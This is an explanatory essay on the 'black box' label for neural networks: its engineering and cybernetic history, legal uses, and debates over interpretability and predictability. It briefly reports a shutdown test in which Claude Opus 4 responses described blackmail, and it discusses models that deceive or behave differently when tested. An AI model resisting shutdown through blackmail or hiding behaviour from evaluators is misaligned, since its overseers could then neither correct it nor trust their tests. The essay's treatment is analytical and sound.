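# The "Black Box" Label for Neural Networks: Its History, Its Use in Law, and Whether Opacity Means Unpredictability

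## What it means to call a neural network a black box

A black box is a system that people know or study only through its inputs and outputs. Engineers have used the phrase since the Second World War, first for electronic equipment and later for brains, firms and economies. In writing about artificial intelligence (AI), it usually has the stronger meaning of a system whose inner workings people cannot understand. Writers apply it mainly to neural networks, the kind of program behind chatbots, image recognition and a good deal of medical software.

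The label matters because people draw conclusions from it. If nobody understands how a network turns an X-ray into a diagnosis, it can seem that nobody can predict what the network will do next, that no test can show it is reliable, and that nobody can fairly be blamed when it goes wrong. Whether any of these conclusions follows depends on what a neural network is and what exactly the label means.

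### A network small enough to read

A neural network is a long calculation. It takes in numbers (such as the brightness of each pixel), passes them through layers of simple units, and outputs other numbers (such as a score for "dog" and a score for "cat"). Each unit multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds up the results together with a constant called a bias, and applies a fixed "activation function" to the sum. The textbook chapter *Neural Networks and Neural Language Models* presents three activation functions. One of them, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), is a popular choice that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. The layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers, although they need not be concealed.

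Here is a complete network with two inputs, two hidden units and one output:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)
y = h1 − 2·h2

Working through the formulas from input to output is the forward pass. With inputs of 0 or 1 there are only four cases.

| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | y = h1 − 2·h2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

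The output is 1 when exactly one of the two inputs is 1. This function, called "exclusive or" or XOR, is the standard illustration of why networks need hidden layers. A single unit computes one weighted sum, w1·x1 + w2·x2 + b, and outputs 1 when the sum is above zero. To compute XOR, its sums for (0, 1) and (1, 0) would both have to be positive, and its sums for (0, 0) and (1, 1) would both have to be zero or less. No weights can do this, because each pair of sums adds up to the same total, w1 + w2 + 2b, which can't be both positive and zero or less. *The XOR Problem*, a chapter of a university course, notes that a single unit can compute 14 of the 16 possible yes-or-no functions of two yes-or-no inputs, all but XOR and its opposite. The hidden layer solves the problem by converting both (0, 1) and (1, 0) to h1 = 1, h2 = 0, so the output unit no longer has to treat them separately.

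A person can understand how this network works. The unit h1 counts how many inputs are on, h2 counts how many are on beyond one, and the output is h1 minus twice h2. Anyone who sees this can also predict the network's output for inputs that nobody has tried. For example, the input (3, 0) gives 3 − 2·2 = −1.

A different network computes h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2), h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1) and y = h1 + h2. It gives the same answers in all four rows of the table. Given (3, 0), it outputs 3. This small example shows much of the worry about black boxes, because a tester who had only the table could not tell the two networks apart, while someone who read the formulas could do so at once.

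### What changes when training sets the weights

The small network has nine adjustable numbers, six weights and three biases (two of them zero), which a person chose to do a particular job. In networks large enough to be useful, a procedure called training sets these numbers from examples instead. *Deep Learning* (Marcus, 2018) describes the usual arrangement, in which an algorithm takes a large set of labeled inputs, such as images of handwritten digits with labels like "this image is a 2", and adjusts the connections until each input tends to produce its label.

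To see how training adjusts a weight, suppose the weight on h2 in the small network is −1.5 instead of −2 and everything else is correct. On the input (1, 1), the output is 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, but the label is 0, so the squared error is 0.25. The slope of the squared error with respect to the weight is 2 × 0.5 × h2 = 1. This is positive, so lowering the weight lowers the error. With a step size of 0.1, the weight moves to −1.6 and the output falls to 0.4. Each repetition reduces the remaining gap between the output and the label by a fifth, and the weight approaches −2. The other three inputs don't affect this weight, because h2 is zero for them. Back-propagation calculates these slopes for every weight at once, and gradient descent moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error.

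Training does not favour weights that a person could read. In his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote that generative AI systems are "grown more than they are built", a phrase he borrowed from his co-founder Chris Olah. He wrote that researchers who look inside these systems see "vast matrices of billions of numbers".

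Anyone who has the network's file can read all of its numbers, but it is hard to work out what they mean. The image-recognition network that set off the deep learning boom in 2012 had 60 million parameters (weights and biases together), and the largest models now have trillions. A person reading one number a second, without sleep, would need a little under two years to finish the 2012 network and about 32,000 years to finish a trillion-parameter model. They would still have only a list of numbers, with no explanation like "h1 counts how many inputs are on".

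Researchers disagree about how well neural networks are understood. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the AI company Goodfire, challenged part of the usual claim that no one can say what most of the numbers do. He wrote in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that in one open model, Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or the negative side of one unit's activity) have a single main job that a person can name. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center replied that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models, as *Media Monitor* (2026) relayed from MIT Technology Review. The two figures probably measure different things. Someone who knows that h2 responds only when both inputs are on knows its job, but also needs the −2 that connects it to the output to know what the network does. In a large model, a single unit may have thousands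 of such connections.

### Six claims under one label

People who call a neural network a black box may mean that it is secret, unintelligible, random, unpredictable, untestable or unaccountable, and they often mean several of these at once. *The Black Box Has Dark Corners*, a short popular article, lists several fears together: that nobody can explain a decision, that tiny changes to an input produce erratic outputs, that biased results appear without warning, and that people are harmed without recourse. These are different complaints, and addressing one may not help with another.

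A network can be a black box because its owner keeps it secret. Developers often hide a model to protect intellectual property, according to Scientific American's *Why We Need to See Inside AI's Black Box*, and they can also hide the training data. The nine-number network would become a black box of this kind if a company put it behind a web page and kept the formulas to itself. *The Model, the Mind, and the Brain* (Henry, 2026) makes the same point about chatbots. An outsider sends text and gets text back, but a person with the weights can read the model's internal state layer by layer. Publishing the algorithm, the data and the model ends the secrecy, but Scientific American also describes a situation in which all three are open and researchers still do not fully understand how the model works.

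That condition is a lack of interpretability, the degree to which people can understand how a model turns its inputs into its outputs. A bicycle is highly interpretable because anyone can see how the pedals move the chain and the chain turns the wheel. Opacity is a broader term for any case in which a person cannot understand a system, whether because of secrecy, lack of training or complexity. It depends on the person, so the XOR network is opaque to a reader who has never learned algebra.

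A system is deterministic if the same input in the same state always gives the same output. Calling a system random means saying it lacks this property. A pocket calculator is deterministic, so it always gives 391 for 17 × 23. The forward pass worked through above is deterministic too. Chatbots commonly add a random draw when choosing each next word, but their operators include it on purpose.

Predictability is how well a given observer can say in advance what a system will do. If a gambler bets one pound on each of a thousand coin tosses, nobody can reliably predict the next toss, but anyone can say that heads will almost certainly come up between 450 and 550 times and that the gambler cannot lose more than a thousand pounds. These are predictions about a single output, a rate and a worst case. Because a system can be predictable in some of these respects and not others, calling a neural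 network "unpredictable" is incomplete without saying what is being predicted.

A system is testable if trials can show whether it meets a stated requirement. For example, a smoke alarm can be tested by holding a smoking match under it. Engineers call this black-box testing because the tester doesn't open the case. The test doesn't establish whether the alarm would respond to other kinds of smoke, or with next year's battery.

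Accountability differs in kind from all of these because it is an arrangement under which an identifiable person or body must answer for a system's effects and bear the consequences. A restaurant, for example, must answer for poisoning its guests, whichever cook was on duty. Examining the system itself, like examining the restaurant's kitchen equipment, cannot show whether such an arrangement exists.

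### The argument from opacity

Much of the label's negative force comes from real failures. Scientific American describes how Dean Pomerleau trained a neural network to steer a Humvee by letting it learn from a few minutes of human driving at a time. The trips went well until the vehicle swerved at a bridge, and Pomerleau avoided a crash only by grabbing the wheel. There was no line of code to check for the cause, so Pomerleau had to "open up the black box", as the engineer put it, and work out what had happened inside.

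Experiences like this one suggest a general inference, the argument from opacity. In premises it runs:

1. Nobody can interpret neural networks.
2. Nobody can predict what nobody can interpret.
3. Nobody can adequately test what nobody can predict, and nobody can fairly answer for it.

It follows that nobody can adequately test neural networks or fairly answer for them. The argument is valid if its words keep the same meaning throughout. But "predict" might mean forecasting a single output in premise 2 and estimating a failure rate in premise 3, in which case the conclusion doesn't follow. Premise 1 is also too broad to be true, since the XOR network is a neural network and is easy to interpret. The premise needs to be limited to large trained networks, and it needs to be clear about whether "nobody can" means nobody yet or nobody ever. Henry, who takes the hopeful side, points out that biologists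 have had the full wiring diagram of a worm with 302 neurons since the 1980s and still argue about what it does.

*How Can We Trust AI If We Don't Know How It Works*, a Scientific American essay first published by The Conversation, bluntly infers unpredictability from opacity. It argues that the inner workings of many AI systems are impenetrable, "making them fundamentally unexplainable and unpredictable". Since trust depends on being able to anticipate behaviour, it concludes that AI is not trustworthy. Its example is a self-driving car that must choose between hitting a child and swerving. Nobody can look through the system's trillions of parameters and say why it chose as it did. But being unable to explain a choice afterwards is different from being unable to predict it, and the essay offers no separate evidence that the choice is unpredictable.

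Amodei's version is narrower and harder to dismiss because it concerns harmful actions that a model's makers never intended. Amodei argues that researchers do not understand the model's internal mechanisms, so they "cannot meaningfully predict such behaviors" and struggle to rule them out. The same essay grants that the systems are usually accurate. Amodei is worried about rare cases, particularly deception, where a model's outward behaviour is the least reliable evidence, and compares relying on it to finding out whether someone is a terrorist by asking them. The physicist Barak Shoshany, whose lecture slides Henry quotes, applies the same concern to testing, which "alone cannot guarantee that an AI acquired the desired goals", especially if the model can recognise a test and behave differently under it. On this view, opacity is a problem because it leaves researchers with only behaviour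 as evidence in the cases where behaviour may mislead them.

In *The Black Box Myth*, the critic Eryk Salvaggio (2025) rejects this inference. Salvaggio accepts that the weights are opaque and that engineers cannot edit them precisely, but writes, "That doesn't mean we don't know how the systems work." Companies choose the training data, the standing instructions and the criteria for judging outputs, and they can disclose those choices and answer for them even if the mechanism in between remains unclear. If that is right, companies can be held accountable before researchers can interpret their models. Salvaggio is less convincing on prediction. When Anthropic tested its model Claude Opus 4 with an invented scenario in which an engineer planned to shut it down, 84% of the responses described blackmail. Salvaggio calls the result unsurprising because the prompt left only blackmail or acceptance,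 but it is much easier to find a figure unsurprising once it is known than to predict it.

A more direct challenge to the idea that opacity means unpredictability comes from philosophy. AlphaFold 2, a neural network that predicts the shapes of proteins, has produced more than 200 million structures, and comparisons with data show that a high fraction are very accurate. From this record, Beisbart (2026), in *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence*, thinks it fair to say that people are justified in believing the next prediction will be true or an excellent approximation. Beisbart is predicting that the output will be right, which is different from predicting what the output will be. Whether this kind of prediction is enough depends on the use, since a biologist who can check a structure in the laboratory needs less assurance than a passenger in Pomerleau's Humvee.

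The three premises call for different kinds of evidence. How much of a network people can read is a question for researchers who study the internals of networks. The link between understanding and prediction is partly a philosophical question and partly one of forecasting records. The last premise is a question for test engineers, courts and regulators. The sections below first trace how a phrase from wartime electronics came to be applied to neural networks, then examine each premise in turn.

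## How the term passed from wartime circuits to neural networks

### Circuits known by their terminals

Electrical engineers treated circuits as black boxes long before anyone used the phrase. According to *Equivalent Circuits of Linear Active Four-Terminal Networks* (1948), the engineer G. A. Campbell proved in 1911 that any passive network (one without amplifiers) with two input terminals and two output terminals behaves, from outside, like a standard three-element circuit.

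For example, one box could contain three 1-ohm resistors joined in a T, and another could contain three 3-ohm resistors joined in a triangle, with only the terminals of each showing. If one amp flows into the input and nothing is connected to the output, either box shows two volts at the input and one volt at the output. No other electrical measurement at the terminals tells them apart. An engineer who wants to use the box in a larger circuit doesn't need to know which arrangement is inside.

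In 1921 the German engineer Franz Breisig described four-terminal circuits purely by their voltage equations. In modern notation these are:

V1 = z11·I1 + z12·I2
V2 = z21·I1 + z22·I2

V1 and I1 are the voltage and current at the input, V2 and I2 are those at the output, and the four z's are numbers that an engineer can measure. For both boxes above, z11 and z22 are 2, and z12 and z21 are 1. In his 1926 doctoral thesis, the German mathematician Wilhelm Cauer worked on the reverse problem of how to find circuits that would produce a desired behaviour. He later also asked which circuits are equivalent to each other. *Life and Work of Wilhelm Cauer* (Cauer, Mathis and Pauli, 2000) calls the unknown circuit in this problem a "black-box", but nothing it quotes shows that Cauer used the term.

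### The wartime boxes

The phrase "black box" originally described metal housings. The entry *black box* (2020) on the etymology website Wordorigins quotes a 1932 article about the USS Utah, an old battleship that the US Navy had turned into a crewless target. An operator on a nearby destroyer controlled it from "a little black box" with keys like a typewriter's. In 1943 a newspaper described the automatic gun sight of the B-17 bomber as a small black box full of intricate machinery. These boxes were black, and most of their users did not know how they worked.

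The term's abstract meaning came from radar research. Engineers at MIT's Radiation Laboratory housed amplifiers, receivers and filters in black-speckled enclosures, and the historian Peter Galison traces the term's popularity to these enclosures. In *Pragmatism at War*, Galison (2001) describes how physicists who joined the American radar effort first tried to calculate the electric and magnetic fields everywhere inside its hollow copper components. They had the right equations, but the shapes were too complicated, and the engineers kept changing them. So the physicists adopted a method from radio engineers, who replaced a loudspeaker with an "equivalent circuit" that had the same inputs and outputs, and ignored the vibrating cardboard. The physicists still knew the laws that governed the components, but they could get the predictions they needed without calculating the fields inside.

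An anti-aircraft shell could take 20 seconds to reach a bomber, so gunners had to aim at where the plane was going to be, and they could not ask the pilot. The MIT mathematician Norbert Wiener designed a machine that tracked a plane for some tens of seconds and extrapolated from the statistics of its movements. *The Ontology of the Enemy* (Najafi and Galison, 2003) explains that Wiener treated pilot and plane as a single machine. If the plane rocked from side to side every two seconds, it made no difference to the gunner whether the pilot, the design or the wind caused it. Officials who saw the forecasts found them uncanny, but Wiener never got them to work more than a couple of seconds ahead, and data from one pilot did not predict another's movements very well.

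In a letter of June 1942, Wiener placed this approach within communication engineering, where engineers specify what an instrument does between its terminals before considering "the actual constitution of the apparatus in the box". In 1944 the psychologist Edwin Boring, in correspondence with Wiener, described the brain as "a mysterious box with binding posts and knobs on it". According to Najafi and Galison, Boring also sent Wiener a list of 14 psychological properties to reproduce with circuits. In 1949 an article in the *Bell System Technical Journal* applied the phrase to the transistor, which was less than two years old. According to the article, engineers could use the transistor in a circuit without knowing its physics, since any black box with the same electrical behaviour at its terminals would do the same job.

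### Ashby's sealed device

The fullest early account of how to study a black box came from cybernetics, the science of control and communication in animals and machines that Wiener founded after the war. Petrick (2020), in *Building the Black Box*, finds that cyberneticians adopted a concept that electronic engineers had already described. On 20 January 1951, the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby met Wiener at the Burden Neurological Institute and noted in his journal that Wiener had talked about "the problem of the black box". The problem was to feed inputs into an unknown box, observe the outputs and deduce a machine that would perform equally well. The journal's index (ashby.info, 1951) records that Ashby "first considered" the problem then.

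Five years later, Ashby (1956) gave it a whole chapter in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*. He writes that the problem sometimes arose literally, when a secret, sealed bomb-sight became defective and someone had to decide, without opening it, whether to send it for repair or scrap it. Doctors testing the speech of a patient with brain damage face a similar problem, as does a child learning which way to turn a door handle.

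To explain the method without relying on background knowledge, Ashby imagines a box that has fallen from a flying saucer. The experimenter decides what to do to the box and what to measure, then keeps a log, which Ashby calls a protocol. At 11.18 the experimenter does nothing, and the box hums at 240 cycles per second. At 11.19 the experimenter pushes a switch marked K, and the hum rises to 480. At 11.20 the experimenter accidentally presses a button marked "!", and the box gets 20°C hotter. Since the experimenter knows nothing about the box, throwing dice to choose what to press is as defensible as any other plan.

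Ashby next looks for regularities, using a second box with two possible inputs (α and β) and four possible outputs (f, g, h and j). A protocol of 17 moments contains 16 transitions. The experimenter sorts them by the input and output at the start of each transition and writes down which output came next.

| Input | After f | After g | After h | After j |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| α | f | j | j | f |
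| β | h | not observed | h | f |

Each time a combination of input and output recurred, the same next output followed. The box was therefore deterministic within the protocol, and the experimenter can use the table to predict its outputs. If the output is h and the experimenter holds the input at α, the next output will be j, followed by f for as long as the input stays at α. Switching the input to β will then bring back h. The experimenter can predict all this without knowing whether the box contains valves, clockwork or something else.

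The table also has no entry for what follows g when the input is β, and the experimenter can't fill it in, because none of the known transitions leads back to g. Ashby calls such states inaccessible. An extreme example is an enemy mine that explodes during the investigation. A milder one is an animal that learns, since it can't return to its untrained state. Psychologists get around this by using a new animal.

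If the same combination is sometimes followed by different outputs, Ashby suggests recording more variables, as a chemist might find that inconsistent results become consistent after allowing for traces of chloride. Alternatively, he suggests giving up on predicting each step and checking whether averages over long stretches are predictable. Ashby was therefore already distinguishing between predicting a single output and predicting a rate in one of the founding texts on black boxes.

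According to Ashby, everything an experimenter can learn from the box is a rearrangement of the protocol, "all that, and nothing more". The protocol does not identify the mechanism. Ashby cites Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, who had shown that indefinitely many relay networks can produce any given behaviour. Suppose a circuit has to conduct only when two relays, X and Y, are both on. The simplest design is a contact that closes when X is on, in series with one that closes when Y is on. An engineer could also add a detour around the second contact, through a third contact that opens when X is on. The detour never carries current, because the first contact is open whenever the third is closed, so the two designs behave identically at the terminals.

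Shannon's two relay circuits agree on every input, so no test at the terminals could tell them apart. The two small XOR networks, by contrast, agreed on four inputs but gave different answers to a fifth. The difference between the relay circuits doesn't matter for predicting whether the circuit will conduct, but it does matter for repairing it or working out what will happen if a contact sticks.

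Later in the chapter, Ashby argues that all real objects are black boxes. Even a bicycle, whose workings seem easy to see, depends on forces between atoms that its rider cannot inspect. If Ashby is right, calling something a black box is not a criticism, because everything else is one too.

### Prediction without explanation

The philosopher and physicist Mario Bunge turned these ideas into a general theory in 1963. He distinguished three problems, which the XOR network can illustrate. The prediction problem is to find the output from the system's properties and an input. For the input (3, 0), the output is −1. The inverse prediction problem is to find the input from the system's properties and the output. If the output is 1, the input could have been (0, 1), (1, 0) or many other pairs. The explanation problem is to find what kind of system could have produced a set of observed inputs and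 outputs. Many different networks fit the four rows of the XOR table. Unlike the prediction problem, which typically has a definite answer, the other two often have many possible answers.

This history is a problem for the second premise of the argument from opacity, that nobody can predict a system that nobody can interpret. Ashby, Wiener and Bunge used the phrase "black box" for situations where someone predicts a system's behaviour without knowing its mechanism. However, they did not show that such predictions are always possible. Wiener's forecasts failed after a couple of seconds, and Ashby's table gives no prediction for the one combination that never came up.

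In the preface to the 1961 edition of *Cybernetics* (1948), Wiener also contrasts the black box with a white box. A black box is an apparatus that performs a definite operation on its input, though we may have no information about the structure that performs it. A white box is one that an engineer has built to a plan to get a chosen relation between input and output. Wiener describes how to copy a black box using a set of white ones. An engineer feeds the same random electrical noise into all of them. The white boxes are designed so that the square of each one's output averages 1 over time and the product of the outputs of any two different white boxes averages 0. Suppose the black box's output is 3·w1 + 2·w2, where w1 and w2 are the outputs of two white boxes. Multiplying it by w1 and averaging gives 3 × 1 + 2 × 0 = 3, the first white box's weight in the copy. Doing the same with w2 gives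 2. Feedback devices can set these weights automatically, and the finished copy will do what the black box does "even though its internal structure may be vastly different".

People who train neural networks similarly adjust a structure of known parts until its outputs match those of something nobody can write down as a formula, such as a person sorting photographs of cats and dogs. Wiener also mentions the same measure of error, the mean square. In his terms, the person is the black box, and the network begins as something close to a white box, since its builders know every part and connection. Over the next few decades, people moved the "black box" label from the system being imitated to the network.

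### Neutral uses, and Latour's "blackboxing"

Many engineers never stopped using the phrase as a neutral technical term. In black-box testing, software testers ignore the program's code, even when they could read it. In system identification, the branch of engineering that builds mathematical models from measurements, a black-box model is a flexible formula whose parameters have no physical meaning. To model the temperature of a room, an engineer could write down the physics of the walls and the heater, or could fit a general formula to a month of thermometer readings. The fitted formula is a black-box model, and it is often the sensible choice if the physics is unknown or not worth modeling. The 1995 survey *Nonlinear Black-Box Modeling in System Identification*, by Jonas Sjöberg, Lennart Ljung and colleagues, covers neural networks alongside wavelets and fuzzy rules.

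The French sociologist Bruno Latour used the term "blackboxing" to describe how a technology's success hides the work of the scientists and engineers behind it. When a machine is reliable, people attend only to what goes in and what comes out. One of Latour's examples is an overhead projector, which a lecturer barely notices until it breaks down and repairers open it to find many parts, each with its own job. This kind of black box stays closed because nobody has a reason to open it while it works.

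Another breakdown occurred in 1991, when a self-driving Humvee developed by Dean Pomerleau, then a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, swerved at a bridge, according to a 2016 *Nature* article by the science journalist Davide Castelvecchi. Opening the box did not help in the same way, because no single part had failed and nobody could find the fault by reading the network's weights, even though Pomerleau's networks of that period had only a few thousand, far fewer than later ones. Pomerleau spoke of opening the black box, but he found the fault essentially by Ashby's method, showing the software various images and watching how it responded. The network had been using the grass at the sides of the road as its guide, and the bridge had no grass.

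### How the label became a complaint

It is hard to say who first called a neural network a black box. In 1990 Anna Hart and Jeremy Wyatt published *Evaluating Black-Boxes as Medical Decision Aids*, whose subtitle identifies the black boxes as neural networks. The paper shows that the usage had begun by then, but earlier examples may well exist. The Humvee story is weaker evidence because Castelvecchi published it 25 years after the event, when the phrase was already common, so it doesn't establish what Pomerleau called the network in 1991.

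An early use of the term in medicine makes sense because doctors had been trying out expert systems since the 1970s. These systems followed written rules, such as "if the patient has these symptoms, suspect this infection", and could list the rules behind a recommendation, while a neural network gave only the recommendation. During the 1990s many researchers tried to close this gap by extracting rules from trained networks. A 1995 survey by Robert Andrews, Joachim Diederich and Alan Tickle distinguished "decompositional" methods, which derive rules from the weights of individual units, from "pedagogical" methods, which treat the network as a black box and learn rules from its outputs. Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik's program Trepan (1996), a pedagogical method, queries a trained network and builds a decision tree that gives nearly the same outputs.

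Shannon's point limits what such a tree can explain. A pedagogical method that tested the XOR network on its four basic inputs would produce the rule "output 1 if exactly one input is on". The rule is correct, but it is equally correct for the other small network, which works differently. Such rules are post hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after the fact and which may not match what the model did.

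In *Are Artificial Neural Networks Black Boxes?* (1997), José Manuel Benítez, Juan Luis Castro and Ignacio Requena described the lack of a satisfactory explanation of a network's behaviour as one of the major criticisms of neural networks, so the complaint was well established by then. They argued that it does not apply to a common type of network with one hidden layer, because such a network is mathematically equivalent to a set of fuzzy rules. Fuzzy rules are if-then statements whose conditions can be partly true.

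The proof depends on a neat property of the logistic function, the activation function in those networks, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A hidden unit adds up its weighted inputs and then applies this function to the total. It would get exactly the same result by applying the function to each weighted input separately and combining the results, two at a time, with the formula:

p ∗ q = pq / (pq + (1 − p)(1 − q))

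Each separate result can then represent the degree to which a condition such as "this input is large" is true. The formula combines these degrees much as a person weighs evidence. Two degrees of 0.8 give about 0.94, while 0.8 and 0.2 cancel out to 0.5. Each hidden unit therefore becomes one rule, with a condition for every input.

This translation is exact, unlike Trepan's tree, but it keeps all of the network's complexity. A network with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 hidden units becomes 1,000 rules with 1,000 conditions each, and few people would find a million conditions easier to understand than a million weights. The translation gives the network an interpretation in the mathematical sense, but whether a person can use it depends on the network's size.

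The statistician Leo Breiman thought that the demand for readable models was often a mistake. Breiman's essay *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001) begins by describing nature as a black box that produces data. Most statisticians, in Breiman's account, assume a fairly simple model of what happens inside the box and then estimate its parameters. A small minority treat the inside as unknown and look for any algorithm, such as a neural network or a large collection of decision trees, that predicts nature's outputs well. Breiman sided with the minority. If a simple model predicts badly, its parameters may be easy to read but describe a mechanism that nature doesn't have. Breiman also stressed that very different models often predict about equally well, which is similar to Shannon's result. Even a readable and accurate model may therefore describe the wrong mechanism.

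The statistician Bradley Efron replied in the same issue that the essay looked like an argument for "black boxes with lots of knobs to twiddle". Efron was applying the phrase to the models, whereas Breiman had applied it to nature, and Efron's usage spread. In 2015 the machine learning researcher Zachary Lipton wrote in *The Myth of Model Interpretability* that people widely regarded deep neural networks as black boxes. He doubted that the contrast with simpler methods was as sharp as they assumed. A logistic regression, in effect a single unit with no hidden layer, can also be unreadable if it has thousands of heavily preprocessed inputs.

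### Flight recorders and *The Black Box Society*

Many people know the phrase mainly as the name of an aircraft's flight recorder, which has almost the opposite purpose, since it helps investigators find out what happened. Vanderbilt (2002), in *Black Box*, credits the idea to David Warren, an Australian researcher who proposed a cockpit recorder in 1953 while helping to investigate a jet crash. The pilots' union was hostile and called the device "a spy flying alongside". Manufacturers usually paint it bright orange so that searchers can find it in the wreckage. The name probably comes from the older habit of calling any enclosed electronic device a black box, whatever its colour. The *black box* entry gives an early example from January 1961, when the New York *Daily News* reported that a "little black box" had helped to explain a mid-air collision that killed 134 people.

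Even a good recording can support more than one explanation. After EgyptAir Flight 990 crashed into the Atlantic in 1999, American investigators concluded from the recorders that the co-pilot had deliberately put the plane into a dive. According to Vanderbilt, the Egyptian government replied that the co-pilot had been praying in response to some failure that the recorders had missed. The two sides had the same protocol, in Ashby's sense, but inferred different causes from it.

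The legal scholar Frank Pasquale used both meanings in *The Black Box Society* (2015), which helped bring the phrase into legal debate. Companies and governments record what people do, much as a flight recorder records a flight, but people cannot see where the records go or how they affect decisions. Pasquale's main examples are credit scores and other reputation systems, search engines and finance. Most of these systems are opaque because companies keep their methods secret, rely on trade secret law to protect that secrecy, or make the methods needlessly complex. Pasquale thinks the law can remedy this opacity.

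Researchers working on rule extraction faced a different obstacle, because they already had the networks they were trying to understand. If a court orders a lender to reveal a simple scoring formula, a rejected applicant can see how many points were deducted for a missed payment, but if the lender uses a large neural network, the same order may produce only a file of several billion numbers.

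## What is hidden, from whom, and how much can now be read

The argument from opacity starts from the premise that nobody can interpret neural networks. Comparing a lender's simple but secret scoring formula with an enormous public language model makes this premise easier to test.

The formula starts every applicant at 100 points. It subtracts 15 for each missed payment in the last two years, adds 2 for each year at the current address, and adds 4 if the applicant's phone was fully charged when they applied. A statistician at the lender got these numbers by fitting a logistic regression to records of past loans and rounding the results. The lender refuses anyone with fewer than 80 points. An applicant with two missed payments and three years at the same address scores 100 − 30 + 6 = 76 and gets no loan. With a fully charged phone, the same applicant would have scored 80 and got the loan.

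The language model is Qwen3-32B, in which Cammarata estimated how many neurons have a single main job. Its developer, the Chinese company Alibaba, has published its roughly 32 billion parameters for anyone to download.

### Kinds of opacity

In 2016 the sociologist Jenna Burrell identified three sources of opacity, which *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) lists as corporate or state secrecy, technical illiteracy, and scale and complexity. Only secrecy hides the lender's formula, so a court order could reveal it. Alibaba withholds some things about Qwen3-32B, including the training data, but anyone can inspect the weights. Technical training helps a person run the model, but its scale and complexity remain an obstacle even for experts, because it has 32 billion weights.

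The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made a similar distinction in 2019 between models that are black boxes because they are proprietary and those that are black boxes because they are too complicated for anyone to follow. One of her main examples is COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. According to Doboszewski and Elder, COMPAS is proprietary, but its documentation indicates that it is not too complicated to follow. Like the lender's formula, then, it is a black box only in the first sense. A commercial chatbot whose maker keeps the weights private is a black box in both senses.

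Zachary Lipton had already questioned the contrast between neural networks and simpler methods. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), he broke transparency down further into three properties that a model might have.

| Property | What it requires | Lender's formula | Qwen3-32B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simulatability | A person can work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time | Yes, in under a minute | No. Each word or part of a word takes about 32 billion multiplications, or 1,000 years at one a second |
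| Decomposability | Each input, parameter and step has a meaning that a person can grasp | Yes. For example, 15 points is the penalty for a missed payment | Researchers disagree |
| Algorithmic transparency | People understand the training method well enough to prove what it will arrive at | Yes. Standard methods reliably find the best-fitting logistic regression | No. Nobody can prove which weights training will reach |

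Even a model with all three properties can be baffling. Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas, in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (2018), distinguish inscrutable models, whose rules people cannot follow, from non-intuitive ones, whose rules people can follow but cannot make sense of. People can follow the lender's formula, but its four points for a charged phone are non-intuitive. People who charge their phones may be better organised, or they may tend to apply from home in the evening. Publishing the formula would show the refused applicant exactly what would have changed the decision, but it would not explain why that should matter.

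How opaque a system is also depends on who wants to understand it. Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, starts from the philosopher Paul Humphreys's definition, under which a system is opaque to a person at a given time if that person doesn't know all the elements relevant to explaining it. Zednik adds that different people need to know different elements. For a loan-scoring system, a bank clerk needs to know what sort of data goes into each field, while a software engineer needs to know about the variables between the input and the output.

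An official who checks the system for discrimination may need information that the system does not contain. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rule that refuses benefits to anyone unemployed for more than six months. Anybody can read the rule, but it may disadvantage women who have taken maternity leave, and finding out whether it does requires data about the applicants. Similarly, a regulator could not learn from the lender's formula whether young people move house more often than old people.

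Most people who deal with Qwen3-32B would not learn what they need from its weights. A company that uses it to sort customers' emails wants to know which emails it gets wrong. A researcher who suspects that the model behaves differently during testing needs to know much more about its mechanism. The first premise concerns the researcher's problem, which neither publishing the model nor educating its users would solve.

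### Whether "black box" is the right name

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, told Canada's parliament that a neural network is "not really a black box", according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. People can look at every number it computes, and "there is nothing hidden". But humans design how such a system learns, not what it learns, and working out what it has learned takes much more effort. "It's a complex box," Bengio said. He disagrees with people who use "black box" to mean secrecy, but his description is consistent with using the term to mean complexity.

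Bengio also said it is very easy to find out which inputs mattered most to a particular decision and how they influenced it. That is too optimistic. In the small XOR network from the beginning, there is no single correct figure for how much each input mattered. When both inputs are on, the output is 0. Switching off either one alone raises the output to 1, so each seems to have lowered it by 1. Switching off both leaves the output at 0, so together they seem to have had no effect.

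Methods that produce such figures for large networks can also be badly misleading. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested several methods that highlight the parts of a picture a network supposedly relied on. When they replaced the network's trained weights with random numbers, which destroyed everything it had learned, some of the methods still highlighted much the same parts of the picture. Those highlights had therefore revealed little about what the network had learned.

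Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope went further than Bengio in *AI Is Easy to Control* (2023). They called AI systems "white boxes" because developers can easily read and adjust every weight in a network, and nobody can do anything like that to a human brain. The physicist and AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes replied that someone can have access to a system without understanding it.

Developers with access to a network's weights can change its behaviour without being able to explain it, which supports Belrose and Pope. When gradient descent moved a weight in the XOR network from −1.5 towards −2, it used the slope of the error, and nobody had to know what the unit h2 was for. But gradient descent needs a measure of the error. If a model deceives people in situations that its developers have never thought to check, they have no error to reduce, and full access to the weights isn't enough to show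 them where to look. Qwen3-32B is also not a white box in Wiener's sense, because nobody planned its weights.

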